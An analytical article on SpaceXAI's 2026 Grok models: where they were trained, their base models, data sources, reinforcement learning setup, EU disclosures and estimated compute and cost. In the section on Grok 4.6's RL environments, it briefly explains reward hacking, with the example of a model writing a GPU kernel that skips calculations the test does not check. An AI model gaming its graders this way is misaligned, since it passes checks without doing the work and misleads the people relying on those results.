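The processor counts may differ only because the companies counted differently. Cursor may have included every chip used at any point, including GB200s, while SpaceXAI may have counted only the GB300s in the main run. The 110,000 GB300s alone could account for Cursor's figure if a single run used all of them, but that is implausible for more than short periods because seven models were in training at the site. Alternatively, Cursor may have been referring to the second 1.5T variant on Musk's list, or to an early version of the larger base model later used for Grok 4.7.

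Grok 4.5 is the most likely candidate. SpaceXAI very probably trained it at Colossus 2, including pretraining, though this has not been formally confirmed. The argument based on the GB300s does not depend on Cursor.

### Which model was Grok 4.6?

In July Musk referred to an upcoming 2T model as Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI released a different model under that name on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places the released model in the 1.5T family. On the European form, updated the same day, SpaceXAI lists it as "Grok 4.6 (fine-tuning of Grok 4.5)" and explains that it started from the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, a saved copy of that model's parameters.

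The company's documents should decide the matter, because they describe a finished product, whereas Musk was speaking about a model that did not yet exist. The card describes Grok 4.6 as "pretrained on publicly available data", which on its own suggests a new base model. Given the European form, however, the phrase must refer to the pretraining that Grok 4.6 inherited.

The 2T model seems to have moved one version number later, to Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says it "uses a new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6. The announcement does not give a parameter count, but the reported size is 2.1T, close to Musk's round figure.

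BestHub's article about V9-Medium contains a similar, earlier error: it labels that 1.5T model "Grok-5", although it was released as Grok 4.5. The 1T model lost the name Grok 4.4, which no other model received. In anything written before a release, the parameter count identifies a model more reliably than the version number. The company's internal names, where known, are more reliable still (V8-Small for the 0.5T base and V9-Medium for the 1.5T one). Taking Musk's July remark at face value would mean overestimating Grok 4.6's parameter count by about a third, and any estimate of its training computation would be too high as a result.

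Grok 4.6 has the same base as Grok 4.5, so the two share their pretraining, and only the location of Grok 4.6's additional training has to be worked out separately. SpaceXAI names no data center for that training in the card, but it mentions data from as late as June 2026 and used Grok 4.5 models to write some of the examples. At least part of the additional training must therefore have happened between June and mid-August, when Colossus 1 was passing or had already passed to Anthropic, which leaves Colossus 2 as the obvious location.

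### Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8

Grok 4.7 needed a new pretraining run, so the evidence for Grok 4.5 doesn't apply to it. Its 2.1T size also doesn't match any model on Musk's April list, which has nothing between 1.5T and 6T. SpaceXAI must have either started the run after 8 April or changed the size of one of the seven models on the list. A new run is more plausible, because the number of parameters is one of the first things engineers decide before pretraining.

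A run that began no earlier than mid-April and ended in time for a September release would have taken place mostly when SpaceXAI no longer had Colossus 1 for its own use. Colossus 2 roughly doubled in size over the same months. Even after the leases to Anthropic and others, SpaceXAI and Cursor had around 300,000 processors at Colossus 2 in July, several times the "tens of thousands" of GB300s for Grok 4.5. No other site SpaceXAI is known to own could have held a run of this size.

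That makes Colossus 2 very likely, but the evidence is a little weaker than for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI didn't name the site or the type of chip in its launch announcement, and the chip type was much of the evidence for Grok 4.5. The long reinforcement learning stage that the company mentions could also have used machines in more than one place.

The same reasoning from timing applies to Grok 4.8, which was in beta testing in early December. By the autumn, Anthropic had been using Colossus 1 for months, and Musk said Colossus 2 had 550,000 processors. The main uncertainty is how much outside capacity SpaceXAI was still renting. If Grok 4.8 shares a base with Grok 4.7, as Grok 4.6 did with Grok 4.5, evidence about where that base was trained would apply to both models.

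### Grok 5

SpaceX has written at least twice that Grok 5 was being trained at Colossus 2. In its original prospectus of 20 May, which Willison quotes, SpaceX wrote that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". In the amended version two weeks later, it wrote that the site "is currently powering training for our next frontier models, including Grok-5".

SpaceX refers to "next frontier models" in the plural, and the other models almost certainly included Grok 4.5, because Grok 4.3 was the latest release at the time and Grok 4.5 came out five weeks later. The prospectus contains no more direct evidence of where Grok 4.5 was trained.

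It is not clear which model "Grok 5" referred to in May. BestHub used the name for the 1.5T V9-Medium. If that is right, SpaceX's statement was about Grok 4.5, but the prospectus is hard to reconcile with that reading. SpaceX expected its next-generation models to grow "toward multiple trillions of parameters", and it still described Grok 5 as in training in June, after Musk had called V9-Medium finished. The 6T or 10T model from the April list is a much better match, though SpaceX did not give a size for Grok 5.

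A commenter in the *SpaceX S-1* forum thread claimed that Grok 5 was using most of Colossus 2 and that its training run was nearly over, but SpaceXAI still had not released the model six months later. The prospectus gives no start date or stage for the run, and the model in training that spring may not be the one eventually released as Grok 5. If SpaceXAI started again from a different base, as it did for Grok 4.7, the public may never see the model that the prospectus places at Colossus 2.

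## How were Grok 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 trained?

From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8, SpaceXAI moved to larger base models and shifted reinforcement learning (RL) toward longer and harder tasks. For Grok 4.8 it also rewrote much of its training software. The company has published the most about Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Almost everything known about Grok 4.8's training comes from Musk's posts.

### The base model of Grok 4.5

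According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the 1.5T base, V9, is a mixture-of-experts model. Neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI gave the number of active parameters at launch, so the training computation is hard to estimate.

BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports Musk's view that the training data for the 0.5T V8-Small, the model V9 replaced, had serious problems of quality, coverage and proportion. Engineers tuned V9 for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300.

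SpaceXAI appears to have put a lot of effort into improving the training data. In its launch announcement, it lists deduplication, quality scoring and selection by subject. Without deduplication, a page that appears 500 times gets 500 times the weight, and the model tends to memorize it. For quality scoring, a small model usually rates each document, and developers drop the lowest-rated ones or use them less. Selecting by subject lets developers raise the share of, say, engineering texts above what a random sample of the web would contain.

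On the European disclosure form, SpaceXAI ticked the highest box for text (more than 10 trillion tokens), images (more than 1 billion), and audio and video (more than 1 million hours each), although Grok 4.5 accepts only text and images. The pretraining data stops in January 2026, according to SpaceXAI's model card, while the form gives June 2026 as the latest date for any training data. Both dates can be right if SpaceXAI used the newer data in later stages of training. Grok 4.5 therefore probably knows much less about the spring of 2026 than about 2025.

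In late May, Musk said V9 had finished training, meaning pretraining and the supplemental stage that followed. Fine-tuning was just beginning, and he expected RL to start a few days later. By 28 June the model was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and RL was still improving it, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The model was released on 8 July, so RL can have lasted only about five weeks.

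### The Cursor data

Supplemental training included Cursor's data. Cursor says that after pretraining, the model "continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor data". SpaceXAI lists "targeted midtraining" at this point in its card for Grok 4.5 and "supplemental training" at the same point in its card for Grok 4.6. The two terms probably refer to the same stage.

"Trillions" means at least two trillion, which is a fifth of the 10 trillion tokens at the bottom of SpaceXAI's range for text. The share could be much smaller, because the range has no upper limit. Cursor also doesn't say whether it counted each piece of text once or every time the model trained on it. Coding assistants reread the same files at almost every step, so records of their work are very repetitive, and trillions of tokens of them may contain far less new material.

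SpaceXAI doesn't define this anonymized "workflow data". It presumably includes programmers' requests, the files the assistant opened, its edits and commands, and some sign of whether the programmer kept the result. This would be valuable because public code repositories mostly contain finished programs, while a workflow record also contains the failed test, the wrong guess about its cause and the second attempt. That is much closer to what a coding agent has to do. Anonymizing the records hides who wrote them but doesn't necessarily remove a customer's private code, and the card doesn't address that.

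Cursor says it kept Grok 4.5's training data broader than that of its Composer models so that Grok could also handle finance, legal work and data science.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering problems. Programs graded some of the attempts, and other AI models graded the rest. According to Cursor, the problems were meant to be too hard for even the best models. Many cooperating AI agents built the practice environments, and Cursor thinks some of these would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

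Task difficulty matters because RL learns from differences between attempts. Suppose the model tries a task eight times. If two attempts succeed, training can make the choices in those two more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, they get the same score, so there is no basis for favoring any of them. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always fails, unless the grader gives partial credit. Cursor's problems must have been ones that Grok 4.5 could at least sometimes solve or partly solve.

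Long tasks also create a scheduling problem. In the simplest form of RL, the software starts a batch of attempts, waits for all of them to finish, updates the model and starts the next batch. If 999 attempts take an hour and one takes ten, most of the processors do nothing for nine hours. SpaceXAI avoids this with asynchronous training, in which attempts can run for many hours while the model keeps learning. Such a system generally works like this:

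1. One group of processors, the generators, receives a copy of the current model, say version 100, and starts thousands of attempts.
2. When an attempt ends, a grader scores it and adds it to a queue.
3. A second group, the trainers, takes a batch from the queue as soon as enough attempts are ready and adjusts the parameters, which produces version 101.
4. The trainers send the new parameters to the generators, which use them for new attempts while the old ones carry on.

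No processor has to wait for the slowest attempt, but long attempts go stale. If the trainers produce a new version of the model every ten minutes, a six-hour attempt started by version 100 finishes when the model is at version 136. The attempt records what version 100 did, and version 136 might have made different choices. The basic method is designed for attempts that come from the model it is adjusting, so stale ones can push the parameters in the wrong direction.

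The usual correction is to weight each choice by how much its probability has changed:

weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the old model

If the old model chose a command with a probability of 40% and the current one would choose it with a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.25, so the choice counts for a quarter as much. But an attempt consists of many thousands of tokens, and the exact correction for a whole attempt multiplies all their weights together. Over 1,000 tokens, the combined weight is about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less likely. A few attempts would then dominate the update.

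Engineers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. They can cap the weights, which makes the correction less accurate. They can discard attempts that are too old, but that wastes hours of computing and removes the longest tasks first, which are the ones SpaceXAI most wants the model to learn. Or they can give a generator the new parameters in the middle of an attempt, so that several versions of the model each produce part of it. Quick attempts also return first, so without some balancing the trainers would receive too many easy tasks. SpaceXAI covered all of this in one sentence of its announcement and didn't say which remedies its engineers chose.

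### How Grok 4.6 improved the same base

In late June, Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. But Grok 4.6, the first release after Grok 4.5, reused the V9 base instead of being trained from scratch. It came out only five weeks after Grok 4.5.

SpaceXAI made most of the changes to the supplemental stage, which it ran for longer than it had for Grok 4.5. The data included high-quality engineering texts and AI-written material on reasoning and advanced technical subjects. The company also used a better optimizer, the rule for how much to change each parameter after a batch of data. A good optimizer makes larger changes when successive batches push a parameter in the same direction and smaller ones when they conflict, so the model learns more from the same text. SpaceXAI does not name the optimizer or say how much it contributed compared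 with the new data.

SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 models to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Each example was a trajectory, a full record of an attempt at a task, including the reasoning and tool use. The tasks covered science, software and office work, and the models attempted them at different levels of reasoning effort and in different harnesses. Checks run by AI models then removed problematic trajectories.

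This filtering is why training a model on its predecessor's work can improve it. If Grok 4.5 solved a problem in three attempts out of ten and the checks kept only those three, Grok 4.6 would learn from work much better than Grok 4.5's average. But any error the checker misses becomes a training example, and a checker from the same family of models may miss the same kinds of errors that the model it is checking makes. SpaceXAI hasn't published the share of attempts it discarded or named the models that did the screening.

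SpaceXAI also added purpose-built RL environments for kernel optimization, computer-aided design and web development. In kernel optimization, the model rewrites a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, to make it run faster. Software can grade this well by checking that the output is still correct and timing the program. SpaceXAI could also run the improved kernels on its own processors. Computer-aided design suits automatic grading too, because software can check whether a part has valid geometry and the right dimensions. Web development is harder to grade because a page that works correctly can still look bad, so a model or a person probably has to judge how it looks for some of the grading.

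Any of these environments can train the wrong behavior if its grader misses errors. For example, a model can learn to write a kernel that skips a part of the calculation that the test doesn't check. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is clearly a practical problem at SpaceXAI, which tests its models on tasks from its engineers' own work, including diagnosing reward hacking in training runs.

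It isn't entirely clear which version of Grok 4.5 the engineers started from to make Grok 4.6. On the European form, SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as the result of "additional post-training and fine-tuning" of a Grok 4.5 checkpoint, which sounds like the finished model. But the model card puts a longer supplemental stage before supervised fine-tuning and RL, and SiliconANGLE describes the same order. Running a long supplemental stage on a finished model would probably undo some of its earlier fine-tuning and RL. It seems more likely that the engineers went back to a copy saved before those stages and repeated them, using Grok 4.5's screened attempts to quickly restore the model's abilities.

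### Grok 4.7: a larger base and many-hour tasks

Musk put the size of Grok 4.7's new base at 2.1T, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. He expected the model to run slightly slower than Grok 4.6 and need fewer tokens. SpaceXAI later offered both models at the same speed and price.

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7's RL run was longer than Grok 4.6's and used a harder mix of tasks, weighted toward problems that take many hours. Longer tasks make stale attempts a bigger problem, because the model changes more before the result arrives. They also fill the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. SpaceXAI's Cursor division lists a standard window of 256,000 tokens and a long version of 500,000, and says Grok 4.7 manages long contexts better than Grok 4.6.

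SpaceXAI also trained the model to work in the harness of Grok Bot, its assistant for tasks such as drafting email and answering requests in the workplace chat Slack. Each harness has its own tools and format for calling them. A model trained on these makes fewer clumsy mistakes, though the skill may not fully carry over to other companies' software.

Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September, but it arrived on 21 September. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, suggests the delay may have happened because RL penalised long answers too heavily, which made the model give up on hard tasks too early and fail to check its work properly.

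A made-up example shows the fault. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens. A careful attempt at a hard problem uses 50,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 points. Giving up after 1,000 tokens loses only 0.02 points, so RL will teach the model to give up. If the penalty is 0.005 points per 1,000 tokens instead, the careful attempt averages 0.35 points and is clearly better than giving up.

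SpaceXAI had good reason to use such a penalty, because short answers make Grok cheaper to run and the company had promoted them since Grok 4.5. But although the penalty saves tokens on easy tasks, it does the most harm on problems that take many hours, which were the focus of Grok 4.7's training. At launch, SpaceXAI advertised that the model works longer on difficult tasks and checks its own work more carefully, so the engineers had presumably corrected the fault, at least in part, during the nine-day delay.

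The launch announcement has only a few sentences on training and does not include a token count, data cutoff or description of supplemental training. SpaceXAI has issued a model card for Grok 4.7, which Cursor says covers benchmarks and safeguard evaluations.

### Grok 4.8 and the software rewrite

On 14 September, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion parameters and a completely new C++ software stack. He expected it to finish training that week and begin RL. If Musk's numbers are right, Grok 4.8 does not share a base model with the smaller Grok 4.7.

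Musk gave his next detailed account eight weeks later, on 10 November, when he said that Grok 4.8 had entered RL, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). SpaceXAI had replaced the JAX and SGLang software with its own C and C++ systems for RL and for inference, which means running a model to produce answers. It had also extensively revised the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Musk said the software rewrite was one reason for the delay.

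JAX is an open-source library from Google for building and training models. Engineers write a model's mathematics in the programming language Python. JAX calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and a compiler turns the result into fast programs that can run across thousands of chips. SGLang, also open source, handles inference. It groups requests from many users to keep the chips busy, and when several requests begin with the same text, it processes that text only once.

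RL needs both jobs at the same time, because the generators run the model and the trainers change it. With two separate programs, the trainers have to convert the parameters and send them to the generators after each update. The two programs also rarely calculate the same probabilities, because they round numbers and order their arithmetic differently. Even an attempt generated with the latest parameters therefore differs slightly from the trainers' calculations, as if it came from an older version of the model. Over thousands of tokens, these small differences add up in the same way as the 1% changes above. A single system that SpaceXAI controls could reduce both problems. It could also give engineers more control over memory and network traffic, which matters more as the cluster grows.

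Faster arithmetic is a less likely benefit, because JAX and SGLang already run the heavy calculations as compiled programs on the GPUs. Rewriting the remaining Python code in C++ mostly saves time on coordination.

Rewriting the training software carries considerable risks. Engineers have to rebuild features that thousands of other users had already tested, and they lose the improvements that outsiders keep adding to the open-source versions. Mistakes in training software are also hard to notice. If the code calculates a correction slightly wrong, the program keeps running but the model learns less than it should. The safest way to catch this is to run the old and new systems on the same data and compare the results, which takes time. SpaceXAI has not published a speed comparison, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether the rewrite was worthwhile.

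The new fine-tuning data may have delayed the model as much as the software did. RL starts from the fine-tuned model, so if the engineers decided in October that the examples were poor, they would have had to repeat fine-tuning and discard any RL they had already done. This would explain why a model due to enter RL in mid-September was reported as entering it in November, though Musk has not said that this happened.

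Musk said that the model's test results were rising during RL but that he was not impressed with its current state. He planned to give some Grok Bot users access later that week, then refine the model for another one to two weeks. It was not generally released in that period. On 29 November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, relayed reports that several variants of Grok 4.8 were being tested through Grok Bot. One may be the especially fast version for simple requests that Musk had described in early October.

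Schock (2026) reports in *Grok 4.8* that, as of 6 December, SpaceXAI had still announced no price or release date for the model, and its developer notes still listed Grok 4.7 as the newest text model. The rumor of a 9 December launch relies on one person's reading of a faint "9" in a teaser image.

### What the European summary discloses

The fullest list of Grok's data sources is the form that SpaceXAI filed for Grok 4.5 and updated for Grok 4.6. It follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and the European Union's AI Act requires one for every general-purpose model. The August version contains the following:

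| Kind of source | What SpaceXAI discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | text, images, audio and video from the internet | the name of any dataset |
| Licensed data | text and images under commercial agreements | the rightsholders |
| Other private data | creator-sourced content and custom datasets from third parties | the suppliers |
| Crawled websites | pages its own crawler collected from January 2024 to June 2026, with X as an example | every site except X |
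| User data | conversations with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs | the amount |
| Synthetic data | material from Grok 4.3 and "other models" | the names of the other models |

SpaceXAI also used examples written by its employees and tutors. The training data includes X posts and conversations with Grok, unless the users opted out. The company also ticked a box confirming that it trained on data from its other products, but its description of that data mentions only Grok.

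In the first version of the form, from 8 July, SpaceXAI listed "social media posts" among its sources and mentioned X only to say that it respects opt-outs there. In the August version, it named X as a source of text, images, audio and video. It also changed its description of the models it used for synthetic data from "internal models" to "other models", which leaves open whether some of them belonged to other companies.

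The July form's most misleading gap is its omission of Cursor's data. Cursor announced on the day of the release that Grok 4.5 had trained on trillions of tokens of that data. In August SpaceXAI mentioned it only as part of the additional training for Grok 4.6, so anyone relying on the form alone would conclude that it was first used in Grok 4.6 rather than Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI may have counted it as third-party data in July, since it did not yet own Cursor.

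The form also gives no proportions, so readers can't tell whether X posts made up a tenth of the text or a thousandth. The size ranges aren't very informative either. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the July version with the forms for ten other models and finds Grok 4.5 in the same top range for text as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters. xAI, Meta and OpenAI each reported using all six kinds of source. xAI was the only one of the nine developers to publish the form without having signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models.

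Even so, SpaceXAI now discloses more than it used to. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which grades AI developers on openness, found that xAI's privacy policy did not directly address whether it trained on usage data. On the European form, the company states that it does. It has resisted similar rules in the United States, where California has required summaries of training data since January 2026. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes a federal lawsuit in which xAI argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech.

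## How much computation did the training runs use?

SpaceXAI has not published the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train any Grok model it released in 2026. Its launch announcements, model cards and European disclosure form also leave out the number of active parameters and the length of each run. Epoch AI, the usual source of outside estimates, doesn't appear to have published any for these models. Its list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP dates from mid-2025, and the latest Grok on it is Grok 3.

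Two rough methods can still put bounds on the amount of computation, one based on the model and its training data and the other on the processors. Together they suggest that training Grok 4.5 took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which may well be less than xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier.

### Starting from the model

The first method uses the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Suppose Grok 4.5 has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens:

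6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The numbers of active parameters and training tokens are both assumptions. SpaceXAI has confirmed Grok 4.5's total size, about 1.5 trillion parameters, but not how many are active. The assumed 100 billion would be one in fifteen, which is normal for a mixture-of-experts model, but the share varies a lot between developers. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and the same share of Grok 4.5 would be about 52 billion. The assumed token count is double the minimum that SpaceXAI disclosed.

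The price of Grok 4.5 gives a loose upper limit on its number of active parameters. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and SpaceXAI charges $2 per million input tokens. If a chip rents for about $4 an hour and runs at 35% of its top speed, reading a million tokens with a model of 800 billion active parameters would cost the full $2 in chip rental. At 11% of top speed, the limit drops to 250 billion. Companies sometimes sell below cost, so the price doesn't rule out a very dense Grok 4.5, but it makes one unlikely.

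### Starting from the processors

The second method multiplies the number of processors by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the training time. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists an H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and counts a Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s. Training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, so a GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

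Suppose 50,000 GB300s ran for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) at 35% of that peak:

50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.184 million = 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 50,000 is a guess within SpaceXAI's "tens of thousands", and the 60 days is also a guess. The 35% is typical of a well-run lab but may be too high here.

The table shows how each result moves when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Example value | Basis | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
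|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | assumed | 50 billion: 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 300 billion: 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tokens | 20 trillion | assumed, above the disclosed minimum | 10 trillion: 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 50 trillion: 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Processors | 50,000 | assumed, within "tens of thousands" | 20,000: 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 90,000: 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak speed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second | chip rating, 16-bit | — | 5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit): 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
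| Share of peak achieved | 35% | assumed | 11%: 0.7 × 10²⁶ | 45%: 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Time | 60 days | assumed | 30 days: 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 150 days: 5.7 × 10²⁶ |

The 150 days cover roughly the whole period from the pretraining data cutoff in January to the release in July, so training could hardly have lasted longer.

### Why the two answers are so far apart

The second result is 19 times the first, so the processors in the second example could do all the work in the first in just over three days. No company would use 50,000 of its newest chips for two months on work they could finish in three days. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be badly wrong.

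The 35% utilization figure is the first number to doubt. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI's "model FLOPs utilization" was about 11%, according to a person who saw an internal memo. This measure counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, so it falls when chips wait for data, restart after a fault or repeat a calculation. A researcher at a rival lab told The Information that most competitors struggle to get past 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". The headline of Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43–46% for Meta and Google.

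The memo probably dates from the spring, when xAI was pretraining Grok 4.5. The Information credits the company with around 500,000 GPUs, and the two Colossus sites together had about 340,000 in January, 450,000 in April and 670,000 in June. A machine-written article, gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, attributes a similar utilization figure to SemiAnalysis and gives it as the reason xAI abandoned JAX. Musk has linked the C framework only to Grok 4.8, so Grok 4.5 presumably trained on the slow JAX software.

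But 11% may be an average over every GPU the company owned, including ones that were idle or serving users. A carefully managed pretraining run would then have exceeded that average. For Grok 4.5, anything from 11% to 35% is reasonable, and using 11% lowers the second result to 7.1 × 10²⁵.

Reinforcement learning explains another part of the gap. The first calculation covers only the text that Grok 4.5 read, but the processor count also covers RL, during which SpaceXAI says the model kept learning "across tens of thousands of GPUs". Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more. If Grok 4.5 wrote 10 trillion tokens in its attempts at tasks and trained on each once, RL would add 8 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds as much as the pretraining in the example. SpaceXAI would also have needed more chips than this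 suggests, because generating text uses much less of a GPU's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does.

Engineers may also have moved GPUs from week to week between the seven models in training that spring, so a model announced as trained "across" tens of thousands of GPUs may not have used all of them for the whole period.

The active parameters and tokens could also be higher than in the first example. With 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, pretraining takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding 10 trillion tokens of RL at that size brings the total to 6.4 × 10²⁵, close to the 7.1 × 10²⁵ that the processor method gives at 11% utilization. There is no direct evidence for this combination, and others would agree just as well. But the known facts about Grok 4.5 are compatible with a total somewhat under 10²⁶ FLOP, without any extreme assumption.

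The estimates vary widely when every input is set to one end of its range. The model method gives between 0.3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵, before any RL, and the processor method, in 16-bit arithmetic, gives between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁷. A total of 10²⁷ would require nearly all the GB300s at the site in the spring, running for five months at an efficiency that xAI apparently did not have. Cursor reported more than 100,000 GPUs. If that figure refers to Grok 4.5 and the run had all of them for the full 60 days, the 50,000-chip result would double.

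### Grok 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8

Grok 4.6 needed no new pretraining because it shares a pretraining run with Grok 4.5. That run is part of the computation used to train Grok 4.6, but it should be counted only once in SpaceXAI's total for the year.

With 100 billion active parameters, the later stages would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 5 trillion tokens of supplemental training and 10 trillion tokens of RL, almost as much as the original pretraining in the first example. As an upper estimate, 50,000 GB300s running for the five weeks between the two releases would have done 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 11% utilization or 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 35%. Some of the work probably started before Grok 4.5 came out, so it may have taken longer than five weeks. Generating the fine-tuning examples with Grok 4.5 also took computation, which most estimates leave out.

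Grok 4.7's new base has 2.1 trillion parameters, 1.4 times as many as Grok 4.5's. If the same share of parameters is active, training on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If SpaceXAI also used 1.4 times as many tokens, as developers often do to keep data in proportion to size, the figure would be 2.4 × 10²⁵. In The Standard's report, Musk forecast only a slight loss of speed. A large jump in active parameters would have slowed the model much more, so the first method's ratio between the two models probably isn't far off, even if both totals are wrong.

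SpaceXAI has not said how many processors it used to train Grok 4.7. If it used 100,000 GB300s for 60 days, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 11% utilization and 4.5 × 10²⁶ at 35%. The roughly 300,000 processors left for SpaceXAI and Cursor in July could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 60 days at 35%, but only if the companies had stopped using them for everything else, including the chatbot. Training Grok 4.7 probably took more computation than training Grok 4.5, perhaps two or three times as much once its longer RL stage is included.

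With the same active share and 20 trillion tokens, pretraining Grok 4.8, which has 2.5 trillion parameters, would take 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The software rewrite could make a bigger difference than the extra parameters. If SpaceXAI raised its utilization from 10% to 35%, the same chips would do 3.5 times as much training in the same time. The company hasn't reported any such gain.

### Could pretraining the 10T model cost $1.5 billion?

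A press estimate puts the cost of pretraining the 10-trillion-parameter model on Musk's April list at about $1.5 billion. This estimate can be checked using Musk's statement that pretraining would take about two months.

Epoch AI's documentation gives a rental price of $3.96 an hour for a GB300, from an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis. At that price, $1.5 billion buys 379 million processor-hours, or 263,000 GB300s running continuously for 60 days. Colossus 2 had fewer processors than that in April, and six other models were also training there. Even in July, a run of that size would have taken nearly all the capacity that SpaceXAI had not leased out.

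Working from the model gives a lower cost. If a tenth of the parameters are active, 20 trillion tokens take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Share of peak achieved | GB300-hours | Cost at $3.96 an hour | Cost at $11.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 38 million | $150 million | $440 million |
| 11% | 121 million | $480 million | $1.4 billion |

The higher price is what Google agreed to pay SpaceX, about $8,400 a month per processor. So an estimate of $1.5 billion is reasonable if xAI's utilization stayed at 11% and the cost means the rent SpaceX could have charged someone else for the chips. This is a fair economic measure of cost, and by 2026 SpaceX did have the option of renting the chips out.

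SpaceXAI's own cost would have differed from the survey price. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capital cost works out at about $81,000 per processor, or around $1.90 an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity and staff. Tripling the tokens to 60 trillion would bring the cost close to $1.5 billion at the survey price, but the run would need about 250,000 processors for two months. A few hundred million dollars is a more defensible estimate for the run, though SpaceXAI may have spent much more in total if it restarted the run.

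At the same survey price, the 50,000-chip example for Grok 4.5, which comes to 72 million processor-hours, would cost $285 million. A run on 20,000 chips for 30 days would cost $57 million.

### Grok 4 and the rivals

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the natural comparison because Epoch AI studied it in detail. Epoch AI's summary estimates that its training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. That label is probably out of date, because the same summary lists the largest known data center at 700,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's later estimate for Colossus 2.

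Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about the resources behind Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled them up. At around $2 an hour, that cost $490 million. To estimate electricity use, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' maximum power of 700 watts by 2.03 to include other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by 0.75 because processors rarely draw their maximum. Over all the chip-hours, this came to 310 gigawatt-hours, from which it estimated 750 million liters of water use and 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements were often vague and that its estimates of both FLOP and chip-hours are very uncertain.

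The two figures are hard to reconcile. To do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million hours, H100s would have to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above what rivals achieve and about five times the 11% in the xAI memo. The same hours would yield 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% and about 1 × 10²⁶ at 11%. Grok 4 may therefore have used much less useful computation than the usual figure of 5 × 10²⁶, unless xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic.

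Comparing chip time avoids this problem. The 72 million GB300-hours in the Grok 4.5 example are equivalent to 182 million H100-hours, about three-quarters of the estimate for Grok 4. SpaceXAI quite possibly used less chip time for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4, even though it had a far bigger site. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fivefold increase on its estimate for Grok 4 would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost twice the highest figure for Grok 4.5.

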